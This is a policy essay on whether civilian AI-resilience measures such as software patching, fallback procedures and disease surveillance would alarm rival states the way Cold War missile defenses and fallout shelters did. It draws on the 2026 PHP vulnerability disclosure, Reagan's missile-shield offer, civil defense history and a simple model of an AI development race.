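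The comparison is imperfect because Sweden and Switzerland both considered building nuclear weapons, and Sweden seriously pursued them until the 1960s. A Swedish bomb would have given the Soviets a reason to see Swedish shelters as more threatening. Finland and Sweden also joined NATO, in 2023 and 2024, so their shelters now protect members of a nuclear-armed alliance. Russia has protested loudly about their membership and about NATO forces near its border, but not about the shelters.

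There is solid historical evidence that rivals change their weapons to get past missile defenses, most clearly when their own arsenals are small. The evidence that defenses set the overall pace of an arms race is much weaker. Official statements often express the fear that a defended country might strike first, but no crisis has shown a government moving to use its missiles because of the other side's interceptors. The RYAN instructions show that a sudden rush to protect civilians could have alarmed Moscow. Permanent shelters in countries without nuclear weapons do not appear to have provoked anyone.

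## Does it matter that AI resilience is mostly civilian?

The fact that AI resilience is mostly civilian does not show that a rival has nothing to fear from it. Soldiers operated the interceptors around Moscow and in North Dakota, while defenses against AI-enabled harm depend mostly on people who work for software projects, hospitals, water companies and town governments. But the people who would have used American fallout shelters were civilians too, and McNamara counted the cost of those shelters as part of the cost of a missile defense.

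### Who does the work

Jackson sorts resilience measures by who would carry them out and assigns nearly all of them to civilians. Individuals would check an AI system's advice with someone they trust before making a large financial or medical decision. They could also report misbehaving systems through a public channel modeled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism. Firms would extend the limits on their own AI agents to agents belonging to suppliers and customers. Companies that run power grids and telephone networks would learn to distinguish agent traffic from other traffic so they could block agents if necessary.

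Local emergency managers get some of the least familiar work. A blackout caused by an AI system may look just like one caused by a storm, but instead of clearing fallen trees, someone has to find the system that is overloading the grid, shut it down and clean up the power company's data. Firefighters know they can cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson thinks it will be much harder to settle who may cut off a data center when an agent inside it is disrupting the town.

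National governments mostly help others prepare, through public education, technical assistance and rules on insurance and liability. They can't do all the preparation themselves because the risk passes between private organizations. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. An army couldn't have prevented the failure, but a hospital could limit the damage by having a working fallback. Jackson cites the case as a warning about AI agents, which could spread one firm's mistake to everyone connected to that firm.

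*The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal by the retired Special Forces officer George Franco, has a similar list. In it, households store food and buy backup generators, and hospitals practice treating large numbers of casualties while their computers are down. Franco also wants civilian companies to adopt the army's practice of planning three backups for every essential system. He suspects that the operators of the Colonial Pipeline, which hackers disrupted in 2021, had not planned properly for running it by hand.

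### Shelters were civilian too

The basements that American officials stocked as shelters belonged mostly to ordinary offices, schools and apartment buildings. But President Kennedy had moved civil defense into the Defense Department in 1961, which put shelters in McNamara's budget. A general ran the Soviet shelter program from the 1970s, though factory managers and city officials did much of the work. Paul Nitze found that program alarming, but nobody seems to have objected to the Swiss one, which was at least as civilian.

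Nitze worried about shelters because the country building them also had missiles, regardless of who owned the shelters. Similarly, a hospital or water company in the United States or China has no weapons, but its government has many. Whether a rival should worry depends on what the defense does and how it is produced.

### A repair that rivals share

Many AI defenses protect the rival too. PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, is a clear recent example. Anyone can download it free, and programmers from many countries help develop it. Xinchen Hui, a Chinese engineer, helped build the engine of one major version. Its funding also comes from several countries. The PHP Foundation (2026), the nonprofit that supports the language, relies mainly on contributions from companies and individuals. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a security audit, and Alpha-Omega,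 an open-source program based in America, gave a grant for further security work.

In 2024 auditors found a flaw deep inside PHP. The engineers could not agree on a repair because each option risked breaking websites or creating new ways to crash them. Nobody knew how to take over a server through the flaw, and the work stalled for months. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) draws this history from an unusually frank statement by the PHP Foundation. The foundation called the delay a structural failure and asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

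The flaw became urgent on August 11, 2026, when the security firm Calif reported it along with a related one. Calif's team had used AI to develop working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to break in. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the GPT-5.6 Sol model with helping Calif identify a critical flaw, and says another security firm, Wiz, found both flaws independently. PHP's maintainers wrote the repair over the next ten weeks. OpenAI, Wiz and the network company Cloudflare helped prepare protections that others could switch on as soon as the flaws became public.

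They almost kept the secret, but rumors spread on social media two days before the release, and Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. The foundation also accused Chainguard, a software distributor, of releasing the repair early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment. At least one attacker may already have known, since InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release.

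The maintainers published the repair on October 21. Companies and governments had taken hundreds of websites offline that day, but Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that website owners had largely escaped a great wave of break-ins. On November 19 PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, notes that one of them came from an incomplete repair in October.

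A website owner in Chengdu could install the October repair as soon as one in Chicago could. The people who published it also gave up a way to attack, which matters for the worry that defenses provoke rivals. Anyone who had kept the two flaws secret could have used them against servers in any country, but not against servers where the repair was installed. A country that deploys interceptors, by contrast, keeps all its missiles.

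The protection is still uneven. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the repair. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get it. If American administrators update faster than Chinese ones, the United States would be relatively safer even though the repair was free to both. China would then have a much smaller grievance than the one McNamara expected Soviet leaders to have, because Chinese administrators can catch up by installing an update.

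The weeks before a release are a more serious problem. Between August and October a small group, much of it American, knew how to break into a large part of the web. Governments want to be in such groups. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, another widely used free program, and reported it to the program's maintainers. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the division because the company had not told the ministry promptly. OpenAI's plan for future cases lets a program's maintainers decide who learns first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). This is probably the fairest available rule, but a government that learns last will still wonder what the others did with the information in the meantime.

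### Reagan's offer

Ronald Reagan tried to reassure the Soviet Union about his proposed missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, by promising to share it. He raised the idea with reporters within days of proposing the shield in March 1983, and repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, machine tools or even dairy machinery. Sharing the shield, he said, would be "a second American revolution." Reagan answered that he would have rejected the program if he had thought it could not be shared.

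Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share the missile shield, but Gorbachev had good reason to doubt him. The shield did not exist yet, so the United States had nothing to hand over, and a later president could have withdrawn the offer. The Pentagon would also have had a strong reason to object, because sharing the design would have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the shield. The summit ended without an agreement because Gorbachev demanded that the program be confined to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused.

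A government that receives a software repair can read every line of it and keep its copy whoever wins the next American election, so it doesn't have to rely on a promise. This is an advantage over missile defense, but it only applies to defenses that people can copy at almost no cost, such as software repairs and published recipes for diagnostic tests. A warehouse of respirators in Ohio or a hand-operated valve at a German waterworks protects only the people nearby. Some of the most useful software also stays private. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their best flaw-finding models to selected researchers. A Chinese official could doubt any talk of sharing, much as Gorbachev doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defense.

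### Air filters and interceptors

Another reason to consider respirators and valves harmless is that nobody can attack anyone with them. The same is true of an air filter or a repaired copy of PHP, but not quite of a missile interceptor. In 2008 the US Navy used one to destroy a failing American satellite, showing that a missile defense could also threaten a rival's satellites.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, observes that many resilience measures "pose little or no threat to others" and that their main drawback is lost efficiency. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is about how to discourage attacks on a country's AI industry, so much of it concerns AI project hardening.

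The Cold War objection can apply even to a defense that cannot attack, as it did to fallout shelters. But an air filter could weaken a rival's retaliation only if the rival relied for its security on being able to sicken the people using the filter. Few governments would admit to that, and the great majority have promised by treaty not to keep biological weapons. Because the filter itself is harmless, a rival need not fear that someone will turn it into a weapon. It is harder to be sure of that for the tools and methods used to make it.

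### Finding flaws in order to fix them

AI-assisted researchers turned the PHP flaw from 2024 into working exploits in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The exploits led the foundation to make the repair its top priority. A rule against writing attack code would have made the defenders look more peaceful, but it might have left most of the web exposed.

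Researchers who look for software flaws on a large scale also accumulate them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first week of an effort in which the security firm's engineers used OpenAI models to examine free software. They found hundreds of bugs, proposed 64 changes to the code and filed 51 public reports across 19 projects, with many more findings still going through private disclosure. Careful researchers are supposed to disclose flaws privately first, but this means that for some weeks they hold a private list of weaknesses in software used around the world. A foreign government may reasonably ask whether American intelligence agencies have seen the list, and Trail of Bits has no good way to prove that they haven't.

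General-purpose models raise the same problem. Small Wars Journal recounts that in September 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to try to break into companies and government agencies. The same model that helps programmers write code was good enough for this, so the group did not need a special weapon. Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos, could both find software flaws and exploit them.

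Having similar tools can reassure a rival somewhat. The same essay describes Chinese models, among them Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, that have abilities like those of Mythos and that anyone can run on their own computers. The Soviet Union had reason to fear that only the United States would ever have a working shield, but China can search the same free software that Trail of Bits searches and fix the flaws it finds. It can also use those flaws to attack, as can any criminal who downloads the models.

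Published repairs give outsiders some evidence of what searchers do with the flaws they find. A team that fixes hundreds of flaws in public is probably not just collecting them for attacks. But a government could publish a hundred repairs and keep the three most valuable flaws for its spies, and outsiders could not tell this from the public record.

### Defenders in foreign networks

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan applies the security dilemma to hacking. A government may break into a network defensively, to see what attacks a rival's hackers are planning. It may also have to break in to launch an attack of its own, often months ahead because serious operations take long preparation. A rival that discovers the intruder sees much the same thing in both cases. Even an intruder that came only to watch could later use its access to do damage, so the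 cautious response is to assume the worst.

Dutch newspapers reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and watched people come and go through a security camera. That access let the Dutch warn the Americans when the group attacked the US State Department. The intrusion was about as defensive as one can be, but a Russian officer who discovered it would have had no reason to think so. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy went further and adopted the phrase "defend forward" for a policy of disrupting hostile activity at its source, which deliberately blurs the line between defense and offense.

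Most resilience work avoids this problem. A water company that can run its pumps by hand doesn't need to identify or spy on whoever disabled its computers. Jackson considers it a strength of resilience that most measures work without identifying the culprit, and that nations and firms mostly apply them to themselves. Buchanan's dilemma does apply to the agencies that supply early warning, but these are few and rarely civilian.

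### Suspicion of biodefense

These suspicions have a longer history in biology. Gregory Koblentz argued in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003) that the skills and equipment needed for biological weapons overlap heavily with those needed for vaccines and ordinary medicine. An outsider who sees fermenters and dangerous germs in a laboratory can't easily tell whether they are for weapons or medicine.

After signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union built up a huge secret weapons program inside Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make civilian medicines. The case is a strong warning against relying on civilian status, because the civilian label was the disguise. The United States has also aroused suspicion. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory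 from commercial parts. Officials said they wanted to understand the threat, which is plausible, but they would not readily have accepted the same explanation from Moscow.

Russia has since made accusations about much more ordinary work. Since 2005, the United States had paid to modernize public health and veterinary laboratories in Ukraine, under a program created to secure leftover Soviet weapons. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that the laboratories were part of an American weapons program. The United Nations' disarmament chief said the UN knew of no such program. In November, Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, and only China voted with it.

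Russia needed a justification for its invasion, so the charges are poor evidence that its officials were afraid. They do show that a government can make such an accusation about disease surveillance and get support from another major power. AI could make such accusations more plausible in some cases. An agency that wants to know whether an AI model can help design a new pathogen has to study, to some extent, how someone would design one, which testing wastewater for pathogens doesn't require.

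### Why inspection is hard

Letting a rival inspect AI systems would be a poor remedy, for reasons Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. How well inspection works depends on whether an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspection is easiest when the technology has a narrow role. International inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the rest of a country's military or economy. AI has a broader role, and its military and civilian forms often look alike, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector who learned enough about a model to rule out military use might also learn trade secrets and military weaknesses.

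Two of Vaynman and Volpe's examples matter for resilience. AI tools that guard a network share much of their design with tools that attack one, and a model that searches for new drugs could help someone design a pathogen without any visible change at the laboratory. They are writing about limits on weapons, but the problem they describe is even harder for a country that only wants to prove it is defending itself. Suppose the United States invited Chinese inspectors to examine an AI system that searches American power grids for flaws. The best proof of peaceful use would be the system's records, which would also show the inspectors where the grids are still open to attack.

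Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies mark their military AI, for instance with digital watermarks, special hardware or separate networks. They point out that governments have created such distinctions before. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos far from cities while the space rockets stayed above ground, so an observer could tell them apart.

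The proposal might help with weapons that their owners are willing to admit to. It would help less with a flaw-finding model, because its user could leave out the military watermark. The missiles' owners moved them into silos, where they were easier to recognize, so that they would survive an attack. A spy agency that uses a commercial model to find flaws has no similar reason to make its work easier to recognize.

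### Work for the weapons laboratories

Since inspection can settle so little, a rival will pay attention to which institutions do the work. Some Americans want to give more of it to institutions that also design weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists built the first atomic bombs, propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the nuclear weapons laboratories. It would run many AI agents on supercomputers to discover what threats AI makes possible and to develop protections. The authors argue that the only way to find out what an enemy could invent with such a system is to try it.

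There is a sensible case for this, since the weapons laboratories have secure computers and scientists who understand dangerous technologies, and someone has to study the worst threats. But the same paper discusses how to keep American retaliation credible if AI finds ways around today's weapons. It suggests preparing many means of attack, including some that AI would help discover, and admits that this could invite a destabilizing arms race. A Chinese analyst who read the paper would find something close to McNamara's combination of shelters and missiles, with emergency countermeasures for civilians a page or two from new means of attack and one group of laboratories at the center of the plan.

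In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) proposes providing AI systems that detect intrusions to small utilities, schools and local governments, with the research funded partly through the Energy Department's national laboratories and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories do not design weapons, and even DARPA's involvement need not make the result threatening. DARPA ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and required the finalists to release their systems for anyone to use. Reagan offered to share missile defense with the Soviet Union but never did. However, open release also lets attackers download the systems.

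The defensive products are mostly harmless, but some of the tools and institutions behind them arouse suspicion. Most of the people on Jackson's list never use those tools. A hospital can install a software fix without knowing how anyone found the flaw, and a town can practice for a blackout without a secret laboratory. The work that could reasonably worry a rival is done by a much smaller group of AI companies, security firms, spy agencies and government laboratories, and governments have some choice about how to organize it. A team that publishes its fixes and answers to a civilian agency arouses less suspicion than a team inside a laboratory that designs warheads, even if both use the same AI model.

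## Does it matter that AI resilience pays off in peacetime?

A rival that cannot inspect a defense can still ask why a government paid for it. A fallout shelter or missile interceptor earns back its cost only in a war, so buying one reveals something about the war the government expects. Software repairs bring a return every week, even if war never comes, so a rival should learn much less from a government's decision to fund them.

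The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization that wanted more civil defense, wrote in *The New Case for Civil Defense* that believers in mutual vulnerability saw protection as a sign of a coming first strike, because "only those who would want to initiate a war" would care about being less vulnerable. That argument is too strong, since the Swiss built shelters without wanting to start a war. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that shelters appeal more to governments with hostile plans than to governments without them.

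### How much a rival should learn

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much that difference matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country has hostile plans. It also thinks a hostile country would have an 80 percent chance of building shelters and a peaceful one a 20 percent chance. Among 1,000 such countries, 80 of the 100 hostile ones and 180 of the 900 peaceful ones would build shelters. Of the 260 countries with shelters, 80 would be hostile, so seeing shelters should raise the rival's suspicion from 10 percent to about 31 percent.

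Suppose a hostile country builds AI resilience with probability 0.95 and a peaceful one with probability 0.9. Then 95 hostile countries and 810 peaceful ones build it. The rival's suspicion rises only from 10 to about 10.5 percent, because nearly every country builds it.

The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 4 for the shelters and about 1.06 for AI resilience. If a more suspicious rival started at 50 percent, the shelters would raise its estimate to 80 percent and AI resilience would raise it to about 51 percent.

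This reasoning applies to only one part of the worry about provocation, the fear that a defense reveals a planned attack. McNamara's forecast of a Soviet buildup didn't depend on what Soviet leaders thought of American intentions, so it would have been the same even if interceptors had paid for themselves in peacetime.

### What the defenses return

Online crime is the most obvious thing that AI resilience could reduce in an ordinary year. Americans told the FBI they lost $20.9 billion to it in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that the real total is higher because many victims never report the crime. The FBI also counted scams involving AI separately for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million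 in losses, about 4 percent of the total, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That share is probably too low, because victims can't always tell whether a scammer used AI.

These figures don't measure how much of the harm a defense would prevent. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion of the losses to investment scams and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. Better software would do little to stop a victim from willingly sending money to a fake investment adviser. Jackson hopes that a more skeptical public would interrupt such crimes, which often depend on people quickly accepting something fake. That seems reasonable, but Jackson does not estimate the effect. If public advice prevented a tenth of the reported AI-related losses, it would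 save about $89 million a year. That would pay for a lot of advice but would barely reduce the national total.

Software repair has a clearer everyday purpose. Criminals could have used the PHP flaws to break into websites, so the repairs were worth making regardless of any threat from China or Russia. The money such repairs save is much harder to estimate, because attackers never use most of the flaws researchers find.

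A working fallback is valuable even without an attacker. Jackson cites estimates that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. Hospitals and airlines with good manual procedures could have avoided some of these losses, though they would have had to pay for the procedures every year, including years when nothing failed.

Disease surveillance has a long record against natural outbreaks. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors had found any cases of paralysis there, and they offered booster vaccinations to children aged one to nine. Nobody can show how many cases this prevented, since the outbreak might have faded anyway. But the risk of natural outbreaks is enough to justify the expense of testing a city's sewage for polio, whatever one believes about foreign enemies.

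Jackson says that stronger biosecurity would help against natural disease whether or not anyone ever uses AI to make a pathogen. This is more true of the basic equipment than of what is added to it. Most routine tests look for known germs. A system that reads all the genetic material in a sample to look for new ones costs more and finds less in a normal year. A rival could therefore judge a country's motives better from these additions than from the whole program.

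The assumption that 90 percent of peaceful countries would build AI resilience may also be too high, because governments often fail to buy worthwhile things. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States distributed about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile, and it had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. If only half of peaceful countries would invest in a given defense, while 95 percent of hostile ones would, a rival that sees a country build it should raise its suspicion from 10 percent to about 17 percent. That is still well below the figure for shelters, but a well-prepared country does look more unusual when others neglect their defenses.

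National AI plans give some support to the higher number. According to Jackson, the 2025 American plan includes better security for infrastructure, investment in biosecurity and a stronger federal response to AI incidents. China's AI+ initiative calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two rivals that have both announced this kind of work should learn little from seeing each other do it. But such work is easy to announce, and neither plan shows how much either government will spend.

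### Civil defense turns to floods and storms

The United States once tried to give its Cold War civil defense a peacetime purpose. The stated aim of the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 was to protect life and property "from attack", but Roberts (2014), in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*, notes that the agencies created for this mission also responded to floods, fires and hurricanes.

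The official change came under President Nixon. Blanchard (1986), in *American Civil Defense 1945*, a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), traces it partly to a shortage of money. In 1970 John Davis, who ran the Office of Civil Defense, asked Congress for $73.8 million, the program's smallest request ever. With so little available for nuclear preparations, Davis looked for more work in natural disasters. In 1972 the National Security Council ordered more emphasis on "dual-use" plans, which would serve in peacetime disasters as well as in an attack. On May 5 of that year, the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency replaced Davis's office and took up the policy.

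Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow 21 days later. Blanchard thinks the arms talks were probably the deciding reason for the change, since even a moderately effective shelter program would have looked inconsistent with an agreement to leave both populations exposed. Blanchard cites no document in which an official gives this reason, and falling budgets could explain much of the change. But if Blanchard is right, the worry about provocation helped turn American civil defense toward preparing for floods.

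Under the new policy, the agency decided that marking and stocking fallout shelters did not fit its dual-use mission, so it put that work off until a period of international tension, when it would look most like preparation for war. In 1966, a group of civil defense supporters, including the physicist Edward Teller and the strategist Herman Kahn, had warned President Johnson that such measures might be "too provocative or too alarming" to order in a fast-moving crisis.

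Federal support for the peacetime purpose was never secure. In 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered new evacuation planning, partly so that the United States could empty its own cities if the Soviet Union emptied its cities to intimidate it. Later that year the White House budget office complained that the program had become too concerned with peacetime disasters, and for one budget year federal money was to go only to preparing for attack. At a 1976 congressional hearing, one speaker defended the shared system, arguing that emergency crews could practice on the disasters they actually faced and that the country did not need a large, costly force that would work only in a war, such as the Soviet Union had.

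Congress finally wrote dual use into the law in December 1981, letting states spend civil defense money on peacetime disasters only if this contributed to preparing for an attack and did not detract from it. Under FEMA's rule of October 1982, *Use of Civil Defense Personnel, Materials, and Facilities for Natural Disaster Purposes* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a state also had to identify substantive projects for dealing with an attack to get any contribution at all. A few years later, Oregon stayed out of a nuclear war communications exercise. In *Comments on FEMA Authority To Withold Oregon's Emergency Planning Funds* (1987), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, held that FEMA could withhold the state's emergency planning money, though the law did not require it to.

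### Whether the new purpose reassured anyone

The new legal definition did little to persuade critics at home. Soon after Congress accepted dual use, the Reagan administration asked for $252 million for 1983. Blanchard records that opponents called the program part of a war-fighting strategy and an effort to "make nuclear troops out of the citizenry." Congress provided $147.8 million.

FEMA then redesigned the program around tasks common to most emergencies, such as warning, medical care and evacuation. Its planners were to prepare for hurricanes, chemical accidents and nuclear attack together, and its surveyors were to look for buildings that could withstand a tornado as well as keep out fallout. Two House subcommittee chairmen said the changes were in words and names, not in substance. The Senate Armed Services Committee had the opposite worry and warned FEMA not to use the money in ways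 that might be incompatible with preparing for nuclear attack. FEMA received $169 million of the $253 million it had requested for 1984.

The chairmen had a point, because a peacetime benefit makes a purchase less suspicious only if the buyer would have bought it for that benefit alone. The 1981 law more or less ruled that out, since it allowed work on floods only where that work also served the preparations for attack. A critic could accept that the new evacuation plans would help in a hurricane and still conclude that the government was paying for them because of nuclear war.

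Later events showed which parts of the program were worth having without the Soviet threat. Further budget cuts under Reagan effectively ended the evacuation program and slashed or halted work on shelters, as the Heritage Foundation complained in *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* In October 1994, almost three years after the Soviet Union dissolved, Congress repealed the 1950 act. Its replacement, printed in the *1994 US Code*, called for a preparedness system "for all hazards". American officials kept planning for hurricanes but did not resume stocking basements against fallout. Most software repair and sewage testing would clearly be worth having without the threat of war, since companies and cities already pay for them without expecting one, but a stockpile of some rare antidote might not be.

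Soviet intelligence watched civilian preparations even when they had an obvious peacetime use. The KGB's instructions to watch shelters and blood donation were part of a longer catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which it shared with East German intelligence. Officers were also to look for vaccinations at important factories, new stocks of special medicines, and hospitals sending patients home to free up beds. The catalogue gave FEMA's street address in Washington, and officers were to report any significant change in the agency's operations. Most entries concerned changes like these rather than existing capacity, such as a hospital's number of beds.

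The officers' reports were less selective. In September 1986 the KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* listed a new West German committee on large technological disasters, evacuation drills near Canadian nuclear power plants, and American checks that had found hepatitis viruses in about 5 percent of the country's blood reserves. The Chernobyl reactor explosion five months earlier probably explains the first two items, and the third was an ordinary public health matter. All three appeared in the same section as a Canadian civil defense drill that simulated a nuclear attack.

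These items had a harmless explanation, but they still appeared in a report on preparations for a surprise attack. The report does not conclude that any of them pointed to war. Collecting such signs was the officers' job, and someone in Moscow may have read about the hepatitis and given it no further thought.

A long list can also mislead people who count its items separately. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* counts 292 indicators in the catalogue. Suppose an analyst sees ten signs, each as weak as AI resilience was in the example, and treats them as independent. A suspicion of 10 percent would then rise to about 16 percent. This would be a mistake if one innocent cause, such as a reactor accident, explained most of the ten. Countries that strengthen their hospitals, networks and power grids at once could produce the same kind of list, and announcing the reason beforehand would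 help.

### An advantage over rivals

Jackson offers another reason to invest in AI resilience, one less comforting to a rival. Jackson argues that a country could lose the race to develop advanced AI and still come out ahead by suffering less from AI's accidents and misuse. Jackson compares the development race to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus its costs.

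In Jackson's illustration, the winner of the sprint immediately starts receiving AI's benefits and bearing its costs. The runner-up starts later and gets similar benefits, but its AI-related costs are 5 percent lower. If AI's costs are slightly smaller than its benefits, both countries gain, and the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. If the costs are slightly larger, the winner falls further behind every year, while the runner-up makes a tiny gain.

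The mathematics is simple enough to check. Call the yearly benefit *b*, the winner's yearly cost *c* and the runner-up's delay *T*. After *t* years the winner has gained (*b* − *c*)*t*, and the runner-up has gained (*b* − 0.95*c*)(*t* − *T*). The runner-up catches up when *t* equals *T*(*b* − 0.95*c*) / 0.05*c*. Jackson does not put numbers on the delay or on the size of the costs. With an illustrative delay of five years, the formula gives these results:

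| AI's costs as a share of its benefits | Years from the winner's start until the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 90% | 16 |
| 75% | 38 |
| 50% | 105 |
| 25% | 305 |

So a 5 percent advantage matters within a generation only if AI does nearly as much harm as good. Jackson chose such cases deliberately and says that resilience matters less when AI's costs are small. The case in which costs exceed benefits is also narrow, because once costs are more than about 5 percent higher than benefits, the runner-up also loses money, though more slowly than the winner.

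Several of Jackson's assumptions favor the runner-up. Jackson holds each country's costs constant, although the winner would have years of experience to help it reduce them. Jackson also assumes that benefits don't compound, although a real winner could use its early gains to build better AI or its own resilience. The measures that lower the runner-up's costs aren't counted as a separate cost. The winner's accidents could also hurt the runner-up before it has any AI benefits, and Jackson acknowledges that the runner-up would then start the marathon with a net loss.

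Other assumptions have the opposite effect. A five percent advantage is modest, and a country with good fallbacks might do much better. The winner may also have borrowed heavily to finish first. The model is best taken as showing that the order of finish could change, but it gives no reason to expect that it will.

Even so, the peacetime payoff strengthens the case for investing in resilience, because it gives a government that doubts it will win the sprint something useful to do. It also changes what a rival might object to. Jackson writes that "real advantage might be gained" by a country that protects itself against AI mishaps in competing nations. A Chinese official who read this could conclude that American resilience is meant to leave China relatively weaker, and an American official could conclude the same about Chinese resilience.

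That would be a different complaint from the one McNamara expected of Soviet leaders, who could have answered an American shield with more missiles. A country that falls behind because its hospitals and banks keep failing cannot fix that with missiles, but it can copy its rival's precautions, many of which are public and some of which are free. Its resentment would be closer to what a government feels when a competitor has better schools or ports. That resentment can still be serious, because a richer rival can afford a larger army, but the rival could avoid causing it only by staying poorer on purpose.

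Resilience could even calm the race in some cases. Jackson sets aside the possibility that other countries would act as spoilers, trying to deny the winner its benefits if they could not share them. A runner-up has less reason to act as a spoiler if it expects to catch up through good management, and more reason if the leader is both ahead and better protected.

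## Does it matter that AI resilience guards against criminals and accidents too?

A government with no foreign enemies would still have to protect its hospitals from extortionists and its networks from malfunctioning AI agents. Americans would need most of the measures on Jackson's list even if China did not exist, whereas nobody would have proposed Nike-X if the United States had been the only country with missiles. Chinese officials can see this, and they face similar criminals and equally unreliable software, so they could reasonably regard American resilience as a response to a problem they share. How much that should reassure them depends on how serious the problem is and how much anyone should trust a government's account of whom its defenses are meant to stop.

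### Small groups and large weapons

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI's most worrying effects on national security will come from individuals and small groups. He uses the term "artificial general intelligence" for everything from today's language models to machines far smarter than people. He doubts that any of these systems will end nuclear-armed states' fear of one another, but he expects them to speed up an existing trend of more people being able to make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. He reasons that if anyone on earth could design and release a deadly, contagious germ, more than one of 8 billion people would try.

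He is slightly less worried about governments because their enemies can retaliate, arms control restrains some governments, and a contagious germ may infect the attacker's own population. A person with no territory to lose and no wish to survive has none of these reasons to hold back. Retaliation cannot deter such an attacker, so a government has to prevent the attack or limit the damage.

Fearon calls this forecast a guess, and past attacks support it only in part. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But the anthrax it sprayed over part of the city two years earlier made nobody seriously ill. Fearon notes that such groups have had trouble producing germs in bulk and spreading them. He fears that AI could help someone design a germ that spreads by itself, which would remove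 much of that difficulty. He also cites a review that found experts divided on whether anyone could design such a germ.

Fearon sees some room for cooperation between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading, and they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s while aiming thousands of weapons at each other. The United States and China might have a similar interest in controlling AI-assisted chemical and biological engineering. But Fearon expects this to be much harder, because giving many scientists access to the biological tools brings large benefits, and inspectors would struggle to spot forbidden work. He is even less hopeful about propaganda, because governments want to use AI for it themselves and so have less reason to help each other stop it.

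These obstacles apply to agreements that restrict what people may do with AI. A country can stock respirators or test its sewage without anyone's agreement. If Fearon is right that restrictions will be hard to negotiate and enforce, both countries will need their defenses more.

But a shared interest does not guarantee good behavior, as smallpox shows. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate it in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the campaign from 1967, and the last natural case was in 1977. Yet according to Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, the Soviet military was producing smallpox virus by the ton as a weapon. Soviet leaders apparently wanted to eliminate the natural disease while keeping the ability to spread it.

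### Defense without a culprit

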